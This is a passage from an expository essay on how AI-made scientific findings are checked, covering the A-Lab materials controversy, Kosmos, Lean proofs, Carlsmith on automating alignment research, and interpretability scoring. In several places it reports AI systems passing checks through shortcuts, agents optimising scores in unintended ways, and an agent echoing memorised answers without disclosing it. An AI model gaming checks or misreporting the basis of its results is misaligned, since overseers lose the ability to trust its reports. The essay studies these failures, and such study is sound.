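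The two forms have different X-ray patterns. The ordered crystal repeats every 4.20 Å. With the usual copper X-ray source, which has a wavelength of 1.54 Å, this spacing should produce a peak where the beam is deflected by about 21.1° (2 × 4.20 × sin(10.55°) ≈ 1.54). In the disordered crystal, intermediate layers cancel this peak. The sample's pattern did not have it.

Leeman and colleagues also checked the size of the repeating unit. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in the matching form of nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it should lie between the two in proportion to the ingredients. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, that gives

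0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203 Å,

which is what the sample showed. The powder had the right ingredients in the right proportions, but it was almost certainly the familiar mixture. (This was one of the two samples that people had reground and reheated by hand.)

Sometimes the X-ray measurement could not have shown whether the A-Lab had made the predicted compound. The predicted pattern for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differs from that of a known compound mainly by a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. In some of the lead compounds, the two metals scatter X-rays so similarly that ordering them would hardly change the pattern.

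Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of its targets, although they find the evidence convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. If all three are counted, the A-Lab made 3 of its 58 targets, or about 5%.

They did not have the raw data for their reanalysis, so they reconstructed it from the published graphs, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive. But they did not have to prove which compounds were in each sample, because anyone who announces a new material has to show that known materials cannot explain the evidence. The article had not done this for most of the 43.

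### The reply and the revised article

The A-Lab's team answered that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab", meaning that the software had not seen recipes for them. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the senior researchers, presented further evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could refine the X-ray data better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

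Giving the A-Lab no recipe in advance is a fair way to test whether it can work out how to make a material. But a material made without a known recipe is not necessarily a discovery, and the original title and abstract promised novel materials.

The article's title no longer includes the word "novel", and its main result is now 36 successes out of 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues refined all the X-ray patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain them. They now class four of the reported successes as inconclusive, because the patterns do not distinguish the target from other known compounds. They say the patterns for the 36 fit satisfactorily only if the target is present.

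The supplement to the revised article covers 42 compounds that the A-Lab made, possibly made, or made with human help. For 38 of them, Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier reports of the same or a closely related material, although one of these reports, on CaFe₂P₂O₉, came out after they had submitted the article.

Part of the disagreement remains because the revised article counts a sample as a success even if its atoms are partly disordered. The team accepts these samples because databases of calculated compounds can represent only ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues reject this reasoning because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and the predicted order was often the only thing that made the target new. Both positions are reasonable. The revised count is decent evidence that the A-Lab can often make a powder with a given composition and basic structure,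 but it provides little evidence about whether the Materials Project predicts new materials correctly.

*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds from 58 targets, despite the correction. The same kind of mistake has happened again with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for designing materials. Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that MatterGen produced a supposedly novel compound that was already in its training data.

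### Where the A-Lab went wrong

The robots worked well. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, 3.9% of the A-Lab's operations ran into a problem that needed attention, and the lab lost about 0.5% of samples to broken crucibles. Leeman and colleagues praise the automation and based their analysis on the A-Lab's measurements. They object to the conclusions that the software, and then the researchers, drew from those measurements.

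Training rewarded the refinement program for making the calculated pattern match the measured one. The team trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was little preparation for judging dozens of unfamiliar products. More training might not have been enough, because the overall match is the wrong thing to rely on. Leeman and colleagues point out that a missing peak can affect the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does. A missing peak may show that the whole structure is wrong, whereas peak shape seldom matters much.

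The A-Lab also stopped work on a target once its software reported success, so a mistaken success was less likely to be caught than a mistaken failure, which would lead to more experiments. The software that read the results was itself part of the system being evaluated. Adam's software judged its own experiments too, but King and colleagues tested a few of its conclusions with a method that did not depend on growth curves. For the A-Lab, the equivalent would have been to measure each sample's composition directly, or to grow single crystals, which give much clearer X-ray data. Interpretability agents that run their own patching experiments and then explain the results are also judging their own work, as the A-Lab did.

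A better check would take time. The A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day, and each one produced a pattern that an expert might have to examine. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyze the patterns, a robot laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. Experts could save time by examining only the claimed successes, as mathematicians do with proofs that Lean accepts. They would then have had a few dozen patterns to examine from 17 days of work.

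### Language models as scientists

Adam could propose only one kind of hypothesis, and the A-Lab worked from a list of targets. Systems built on large language models can propose almost anything a scientist could put into words, so no single standard experiment can test all their proposals.

Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A researcher describes a goal, and several agents based on Gemini generate hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. The system has no laboratory, so people test the ideas they find most promising. In one trial, the system listed existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and specialists chose some to test. Some of these killed or slowed cancer cells in the laboratory. This is real evidence, though many drugs that work on cultured cells later fail in patients. The result also depended on the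 specialists' choices, and the trial does not show how the drugs they rejected would have done.

Another trial resembled CASP's blind tests. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. They found that the DNA takes tails from a variety of viruses, which lets it enter new hosts. Before publishing this, they put the question to the co-scientist, which ranked the same hypothesis first within two days. However, the group had already reported in 2023 that this DNA takes viral tails. The system still had to infer that tails from different viruses would explain the wide spread, which was a good inference but a much smaller step than the years of work might suggest. CASP's organisers face the same difficulty when a similar structure is already public.

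*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a dataset, then analyses the data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report links to the code or paper it is based on. Kosmos runs no physical experiments, so it does the first two of Adam's steps and then looks for support in existing data.

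Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines or interprets results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The synthesis sample has only nineteen statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The range for data analysis is 74% to 92%. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures are also a year old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

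Even the higher rates leave a reader with a lot to check, because a discovery usually depends on several statements. Suppose one rests on three data analyses, one claim from the literature and one piece of synthesis. If errors were independent, the chance that all five are right would be

0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.30.

In practice errors tend to cluster, so the real figure may be higher, and some mistakes would not affect the conclusion.

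Kosmos's links make part of this checking easier, because a reader can rerun the code or look up the paper. For a statement that interprets the results, the links lead only to the evidence, which may be entirely correct even if the interpretation is wrong. Mitchener and colleagues' collaborators estimated that one long run did about six months' worth of their own work. If so, they would save a great deal of time even after spending a week or two checking the synthesis, but only an expert in the subject is likely to think of an explanation that Kosmos missed.

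## Which ways of checking kept delegation fast

Besides describing the Navier–Stokes run, Gusev and Bernal Neira ran AI agents of their own. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimization theory and the physical sciences, and told them to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed laboratory programmes. One person would need about 160 working days to review it all at three days per item, which the researchers consider short for a careful check. The agents ran on subscriptions that cost $800 a month.

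Checking became the slow step there, but it doesn't always. The table compares this run with the earlier cases.

| Case | What is checked | Cost of a check against production | Known false acceptances | What people still do | Effect on throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Every step of the proof | Usually minutes of computing, against hundreds of dollars or more per solved problem | 19 of 44 proofs under a weak placeholder scan; a Collatz "disproof" through a kernel bug | Read the statement, judge novelty and importance | 344 failed Erdős attempts took no expert time |
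| AlphaFold | The method, in blind tests; each residue, by a confidence score | The score is free; a measurement takes months to years, against a minute for a prediction | 10% of residues scored above 90 are off by more than 2 Å | Measure the structures where errors matter | 214 million predictions within about a year; measured structures continue at much the same rate |
| Adam | Whether two yeast strains respond differently | Up to five days of growth, run by robots | Probably 1 of 20 hypotheses | Test the enzyme directly | Over 1,000 experiments a day, but direct tests of only three hypotheses |
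| A-Lab, 2023 | Whether an X-ray pattern fits the target | Eight minutes of scanning plus software, against hours of heating | 4 of 40 inconclusive by the team's count; critics accept at most 3 of 43 | Refit the patterns, rule out known compounds | 353 recipes in 17 days, then a correction over two years later |
| Kosmos | Nothing automatic; each statement links to code or a paper | Hours or days of reading, against a run of up to 12 hours | No filter; 8 of 19 interpretive statements were inaccurate | Check the interpretation | About six months of work per run, by collaborators' estimate |
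| Agents given whole fields | Review by fresh agents, with Lean for some results | About 160 days of human review, against a few weeks | No major error in the part people have checked | Nearly all of the human review | A backlog |

### What a filter saves

The calculation for the Erdős proofs assumed that every genuine proof passes the check, but many checks also reject some true findings. If p is the share of findings that are true, and a check passes a share s of the true ones and f of the false ones, the share of accepted findings that are true is

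p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

For example, 1,000 findings might have p = 0.3 and s = 0.9. That value of p is plausible for proofs written in ordinary prose. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project that ran AI on 700 Erdős problems, in which 63 of the 200 graded solutions were correct and only 13 were meaningful.

The check passes 270 of the 300 true findings. If f = 0.1, it also passes 70 of the 700 false ones, so 79% of the findings it passes are true. If f = 0.01, it passes 7 false ones, and the share that is true rises to 97%.

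If an expert needs 2.2 hours to review a finding, reviewing all 1,000 takes 2,200 hours. Reviewing only the 340 that pass the looser check takes 748 hours but leaves 30 true findings unreviewed. The stricter check lowers the total to 609 hours, only 139 fewer.

The stricter check helps far more if it lets people skip the review. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. If the expert catches a third of the 70 false findings and rejects no true ones, 47 false findings remain, and 85% of the accepted findings are true. The looser check plus 748 hours of expert work therefore gives a worse result than the stricter check alone.

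Filtering also can't stop review time from growing with the number of findings. Even a perfect check would pass 300 of the 1,000 findings, which would take 660 hours to review, and ten times as many findings would take ten times as long. A field that wants to keep up has to spend less time on each accepted finding or leave some of them unread. Mathematicians save time by reading a Lean statement and skipping the proof, while biologists leave most of AlphaFold's predictions unread.

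### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats f as a fixed property of the check, but f also depends on the model whose work is being checked. The scan for placeholders let through 19 false proofs from DeepSeek's model and none from the other two models in the same audit. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that if developers train a model on human approval, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. So a check that worked well on last year's model may have a higher f on its successor.

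Often nobody outside the laboratory knows p either. Kallel and El Louadi point out that OpenAI reported a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem for its ten August results, but not how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a success rate or estimate how much expert time the next batch will need.

The most serious omission is that a filter and a reviewer may make the same mistakes. Two independent checks that each pass 10% of false findings (f = 0.1) would together pass 1%, or 7 of the 700. But if 35 of the 70 that pass the first check would pass any check of the same kind, a second such check would remove nearly all of the other 35 and still let through about 37 in total. More checks of that kind could not bring the total below 35.

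Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine language models grading other models' work made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. People can also miss the same errors as a machine if they run the same check. The A-Lab's software checked whether the target compound could explain an X-ray pattern. A chemist who checked only that, however carefully, would probably have approved many of the same samples. Leeman and colleagues exposed most of the problems by checking whether a known compound could explain the pattern.

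### Rival explanations of speed

Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions on an enormous scale without a formal checker, so a formal checker can't be necessary for fast delegation, even though it is the obvious explanation for what happened in mathematics.

The checker also has to be reliable. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's run, agents built software that produced lower bounds for optimization problems, with certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds survived a recheck. After repairs, a new run certified 203. None of the bounds turned out to be false, but about 30% of the original certificates had not proved their bounds. Lean's kernel has had bugs too, but many people depend on it and some actively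 try to break it, while a checker that agents have just written hasn't had that scrutiny.

Even with Lean's kernel, a proof can pass for the wrong reason. In another group's 2026 run, which Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The list of axioms doesn't reveal this, because the shortcut changes the theorem's meaning.

Calibrated confidence explains part of AlphaFold's success, since users can discard the doubtful parts of a prediction. Often they don't have to look at the scores themselves, because the two main crystallography packages convert pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position, according to Kovalevskiy and colleagues. But Lean gives no confidence score, so calibrated confidence can't be the general explanation.

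Whether AlphaFold made biology faster depends on the measure. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* finds that experimenters have determined structures at almost the same rate since July 2021, when the predictions became available. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* finds little sign that experimenters have moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, a shift one would expect if predictions were replacing the easier experiments. But research on previously unstudied proteins did expand.

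Other figures look more favourable. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports smaller increases in publications, of 2.5% for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. These are associations, and productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. The evidence fits the view that AlphaFold gave biologists usable structures for millions of proteins that nobody was going to measure, but did not much change the pace of measurement. Delegation was fast because most uses of the predicted structures did not have to wait for a measurement.

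Shared infrastructure is a more likely reason that delegation stayed fast, because both of the fast cases depended on it. AlphaProof Nexus did best where Mathlib is well developed, and AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which also supplied the measured structures used to calibrate its confidence score. People had already done a great deal of work to build these resources. If each of the roughly 100,000 proteins in the archive took six months to measure, the total is 50,000 years of work.

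The A-Lab also relied on a shared database. Its team treated a compound as new if the main database of known crystal structures did not list it. But Leeman and colleagues note that this database leaves out many disordered compounds, which the A-Lab often seems to have made. A shared database speeds up checking only if it contains the alternatives that a finding has to be checked against.

Later use can expose errors that the first check missed when a wrong finding makes the next step fail visibly. Crystallographers who use a badly wrong AlphaFold model to recover their phases will usually fail to get a sensible map, so they find out within the same project. Errors can last much longer in a lemma, because researchers who cite it and build on it may never touch the faulty part. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the example of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information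 theory published in 2010. Other researchers used it widely, but no one found the gap in its proof for thirteen years.

The last explanation is that people gave the machines easy problems, which accounts for some of the good results but not Lean's. The A-Lab's targets had easy-to-get ingredients, and CASP16's ligands mostly bound to familiar proteins. Easy problems can make a mediocre check look good. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.7, 95% of the findings that the looser check (f = 0.1) accepts are true, almost as good as the stricter check on the harder problems. But Lean also works well on hard problems. AlphaProof Nexus solved only 2.5% of its Erdős problems, and mathematicians still lost no time on the failures.

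### Why experiments were not enough

Physical experiments may not settle a claim as firmly as a kernel does. The A-Lab ran hundreds of experiments, and its main claim still had to be withdrawn. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

The experiments were real, but an X-ray diffraction pattern often fits several structures. Leeman and colleagues object to what they call a positive testing strategy, which looks only for confirming evidence. They also note that many chemical societies require evidence of a new material's composition as well as its structure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly recommends independent measurements of a different kind where diffraction is ambiguous.

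Researchers at the A-Lab now review the software's analysis. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) describes a set of reactions between pairs of ingredients, with 1,351 scans of 1,035 samples. Software proposed 1,950 fits to the X-ray patterns, and researchers confirmed or rejected them. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) reports that 26 samples could not be recovered automatically as powder and 9 were dropped for poor fits, which left 1,000 for analysis.

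If a researcher needs five minutes per fit, the whole set takes about 160 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. That is tolerable for a thousand samples, but a hundred thousand would take too long unless the software became good enough for people to check only a subset of its fits.

### Carlsmith's argument about alignment research

Alignment research, which includes interpretability, tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much of this research people could hand over to AI. His answer depends on how well people can evaluate the results, and he divides research into three kinds.

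- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a clear numerical measure improved.
- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of evaluation are strong.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much when the work has to be judged, so people can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and futurism, and within alignment, overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe.

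He is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging such work. He counts the analysis of circuits inside language models as normal science, and thinks it has an advantage over biology because researchers can inspect and alter any part of a network and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by checking its claims or by looking at who wrote and reviewed it. In these terms, Lean evaluates outputs, while CASP mostly evaluates a process, since biologists can use its results to judge how far to trust a method on proteins that nobody has measured. Carlsmith expects people to need more evidence about the process when they can't judge the output well.

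He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reach those results with the system's help.

There is already good evidence for the easiest kind of delegation, where the problem is well specified. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gave Claude agents the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as with correct supervision. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built the system,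 hope to hand over problems like this one so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ideas.

*Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers have already made progress measurable in many areas of alignment, and could probably write and refine scoring rules for others. But Anthropic, in a follow-up that used public benchmarks of bad behaviour, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A score makes checking easy, but agents that optimise it will also find unintended ways to raise it, so someone still has to judge whether it measures the right thing.

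Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that success with individual experiments would carry over to deciding whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that it is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Treating them as independent gives far too much confidence, even if every experiment was done correctly. Other sciences can often recover from such mistakes through later work, but with a dangerous system, the mistake might come to light only after deployment. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes are higher and that safety arguments are partly conceptual, so the disagreement is mostly about how much improving experiments can help with the deployment decision.

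Another objection also applies to ordinary experiments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter describes two published figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both measurements can be repeated, so repeating them would not resolve the conflict. According to the commenter, one of them rests on a hidden assumption and measures something else. Carlsmith replies that once somebody proposes this explanation, an experiment can probably test it, which makes the question normal science.

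The commenter answers that this works in only one direction. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that an analysis is missing something specific, but has nothing to check if the reviewer says that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks other sciences face much the same problem and will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. He may be right, but the earlier cases suggest that unnoticed omissions are a common reason findings fail. Adam's model had no way to represent gene regulation, and the A-Lab's list of candidates did not include disordered crystals. The agent that studied head 9.9 never considered that the head might also copy letters, although a single test on acronyms would have shown that it does.

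## How AI-made interpretability findings are checked now

Interpretability agents mostly produce circuits and descriptions of what a feature represents or what a component does. To check a feature's description, researchers usually test how well it predicts when the feature is active. They compare a component's description with one that people have published, and they measure a circuit's faithfulness. Software can run these checks with little human time, but each misses certain kinds of error.

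### Predicting when a neuron is active

Most current scores descend from a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They studied neurons, the individual units inside an MLP block. A neuron has an activation on every token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the three steps:

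1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron was highly active, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts. The researchers called this simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the prediction is no help.

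OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of GPT-4's 307,200 explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which was supposed to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The check was therefore good at rejecting explanations, but it was less clear whether the few it passed were right.

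Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, they wrote sentences containing things it covers, and the neuron was active on 64% of them on average. They also searched a large body of text for cases where the neuron was active, and the explanation covered only half of those. One neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

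The scoring used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" turns up in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

An explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers would thus get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

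Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the model used that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way, perhaps because a single neuron is too small a unit to represent a concept. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the explanations describe only a correlation. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and both explanations would get the same score in simulation.

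### Cheaper scores for features

Researchers have since moved from neurons to features found with sparse autoencoders, and from simulation to yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two popular tests of this kind. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and an excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, the model reads an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

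Detection and fuzzing scores cost less than simulation scores and agree with human raters about as well. With an open model as the grader, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. Human ratings of 81 explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million explanations costs about $200 and scoring them by detection costs nearly $6,000. Scoring is about thirty times as expensive as writing, but still far cheaper than human review.

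A score for an explanation is useful only if it depends on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their explanations and scores. Neuronpedia's software cuts each positive example out of a longer text so that the token with the highest activation is in the middle. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for language models that were given the explanations.

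Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, partly by guessing which version of the software had placed them. If the software instead placed the marks on the negative examples at random, the rule would score 88.0%. The language models also seem not to have used the shortcut much, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. But a model trained to do well on this test could learn the shortcut, and its high score would then be no evidence for the explanations.

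To remove the clue, Chen cut excerpts at random points and had a commercial model called Jev simulate the activations. The correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. The explanations therefore contain information about when features are active, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Even a fair score may show little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model explain the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were about as good as those for the trained network. The gap was wider in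 small models.

These explanations may still be true. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained network became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high score can therefore be evidence that a feature is active on a certain word, but not that the network learned the concept in training.

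Scores for individual features are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of about 250 features in each of two models with fresh random samples of text. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

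Across random samples, the values were about zero for simulation in both models, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. Anything below 0.5 counts as poor. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. The average over all features hardly changed, so readers wouldn't see the problem in a paper that reports only averages.

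Barez and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which researchers treat a high score as confirming an explanation. But when a batch of explanations has a higher average score than shuffled ones, this shows only that the batch as a whole contains information. A researcher deciding whether to rely on one explanation learns little from its score.

Paulo and colleagues also proposed a test of how a feature affects the output. They boost the feature while the model generates text, then measure whether that text makes the explanation easier for another model to predict. The text that activated one feature had no simple pattern, but boosting the feature made the model produce words related to reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so rejecting all of them would discard some that can be explained well by their effect on the output.

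### Agreement with published findings

Scores of this kind don't suit claims about a component's role in a larger computation, such as "this head copies names". Haklay and colleagues checked their agent, the one that studied head 9.9, against six circuits that people had explained in earlier papers. The circuits ranged from 8 heads that complete acronyms in GPT-2 small to 64 heads that track objects in LLaMA-7B. Claude then grouped each circuit's components by the roles the agent had assigned them. Across three runs per circuit, the agent made 6,382 tool calls.

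GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions one at a time, comparing each with all the published descriptions for that circuit and choosing the closest match. The agent scored a point if the original researchers had given that published description to the same component.

This multiple-choice test is easier than it may seem. The circuit for comparing years has only two groups of components, so a random choice would be right half the time. A description can also be wrong in important ways and still match the right option best. For example, the agent's claim that head 9.9 identifies human recipients would probably match "name mover", because no other option in that circuit involves copying the right name to the output.

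Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler system. They ran the standard tools on ten sentences, gave Claude all the results at once, and asked for a description without any follow-up experiments. This one-shot system scored about as well as the agent. Either the agent's extra experiments did not improve its explanations, or they did and the test could not detect it. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the one-shot system could not do. But with head 9.9, the extra experiments led the agent to infer a specialisation that does not exist.

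The published answers were not always right either. An earlier paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label describes something the head often does, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the head's behaviour on new text. An agent that noticed this would still lose a point in the test, because its answer would differ from the published one.

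### Recall or evidence

The opposite error is to credit an agent for agreement that came from memory or guessing rather than from experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the classes of heads, their layer and head numbers, and the job of each class without having run any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit. Claude did not appear to have memorised the object-tracking circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

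Readers could not have detected this from the agent's reports, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and made mistakes in its answers. Newer models will probably have seen more papers about these circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reduces the risk by testing agents on 84 less familiar circuits with planted answers.

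To find out whether Claude was reciting or using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the results of each tool and mixed them with the real ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the system gets the real results, and at α = 1 it gets only shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit fell substantially for both the agent and the one-shot system once α rose above 0.7. A system that relied only on memory would do equally well at every level, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

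There was little change below 0.7, which is harder to interpret because memory may have filled the gaps, or enough of the real pattern may have survived. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name and 0.05 to each of four other words. If the weights are shuffled separately for each sentence, the right name still receives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 on average at α = 0.7, and each of the others receives about 0.16, so a careful reader of ten sentences could still find the pattern.

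The test also can't show how much memory contributes when the evidence is sound, because a model may follow bad evidence that contradicts its memory but still rely on memory when the evidence agrees with it.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's output very little. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (called KQ, for key and query) and another that determines what it writes (OV, for output and value). The researchers swap each set separately and compare the model's predictions before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

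dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD from swapping KQ + √JSD from swapping OV).

They measure this for every pair of heads on 40 examples. A circuit of 64 heads has 2,016 pairs, and a computer can test them all unattended.

The silhouette score uses these distances to measure how well each head fits the group the agent put it in. If a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 if the head clearly belongs in its group and negative if it fits better in another. The table shows the average scores for five of the circuits.

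| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Object tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems always beat random grouping, but their scores are near or below zero. Even the published groups score at most 0.21, so either heads with the same label often aren't interchangeable or the distance is a rough measure of what heads do.

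The score may still help researchers choose between several runs of the same agent. In four of the five circuits, groupings with better silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones. The correlation was strongest for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at 0.74, and absent for the same task in Pythia-160M.

The swap test checks only which heads belong together. If an agent correctly grouped the three name movers but described them as verb detectors, it would get the same silhouette score as if it had described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

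### When the worse circuit gets the better score

An agent that starts from the wrong circuit will describe the wrong components, however good its experiments are. Researchers now often find circuits with automated search and mostly choose between them by faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues recommend splitting this check into two measures. Sufficiency is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit works normally, and necessity is the share lost when the circuit is removed. The indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 87%, but its three name movers have a necessity of only 5%, because the backup heads take over. They also recommend comparing both measures with those of random, equally sized sets of components.

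Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. Their score compares the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible answer w:

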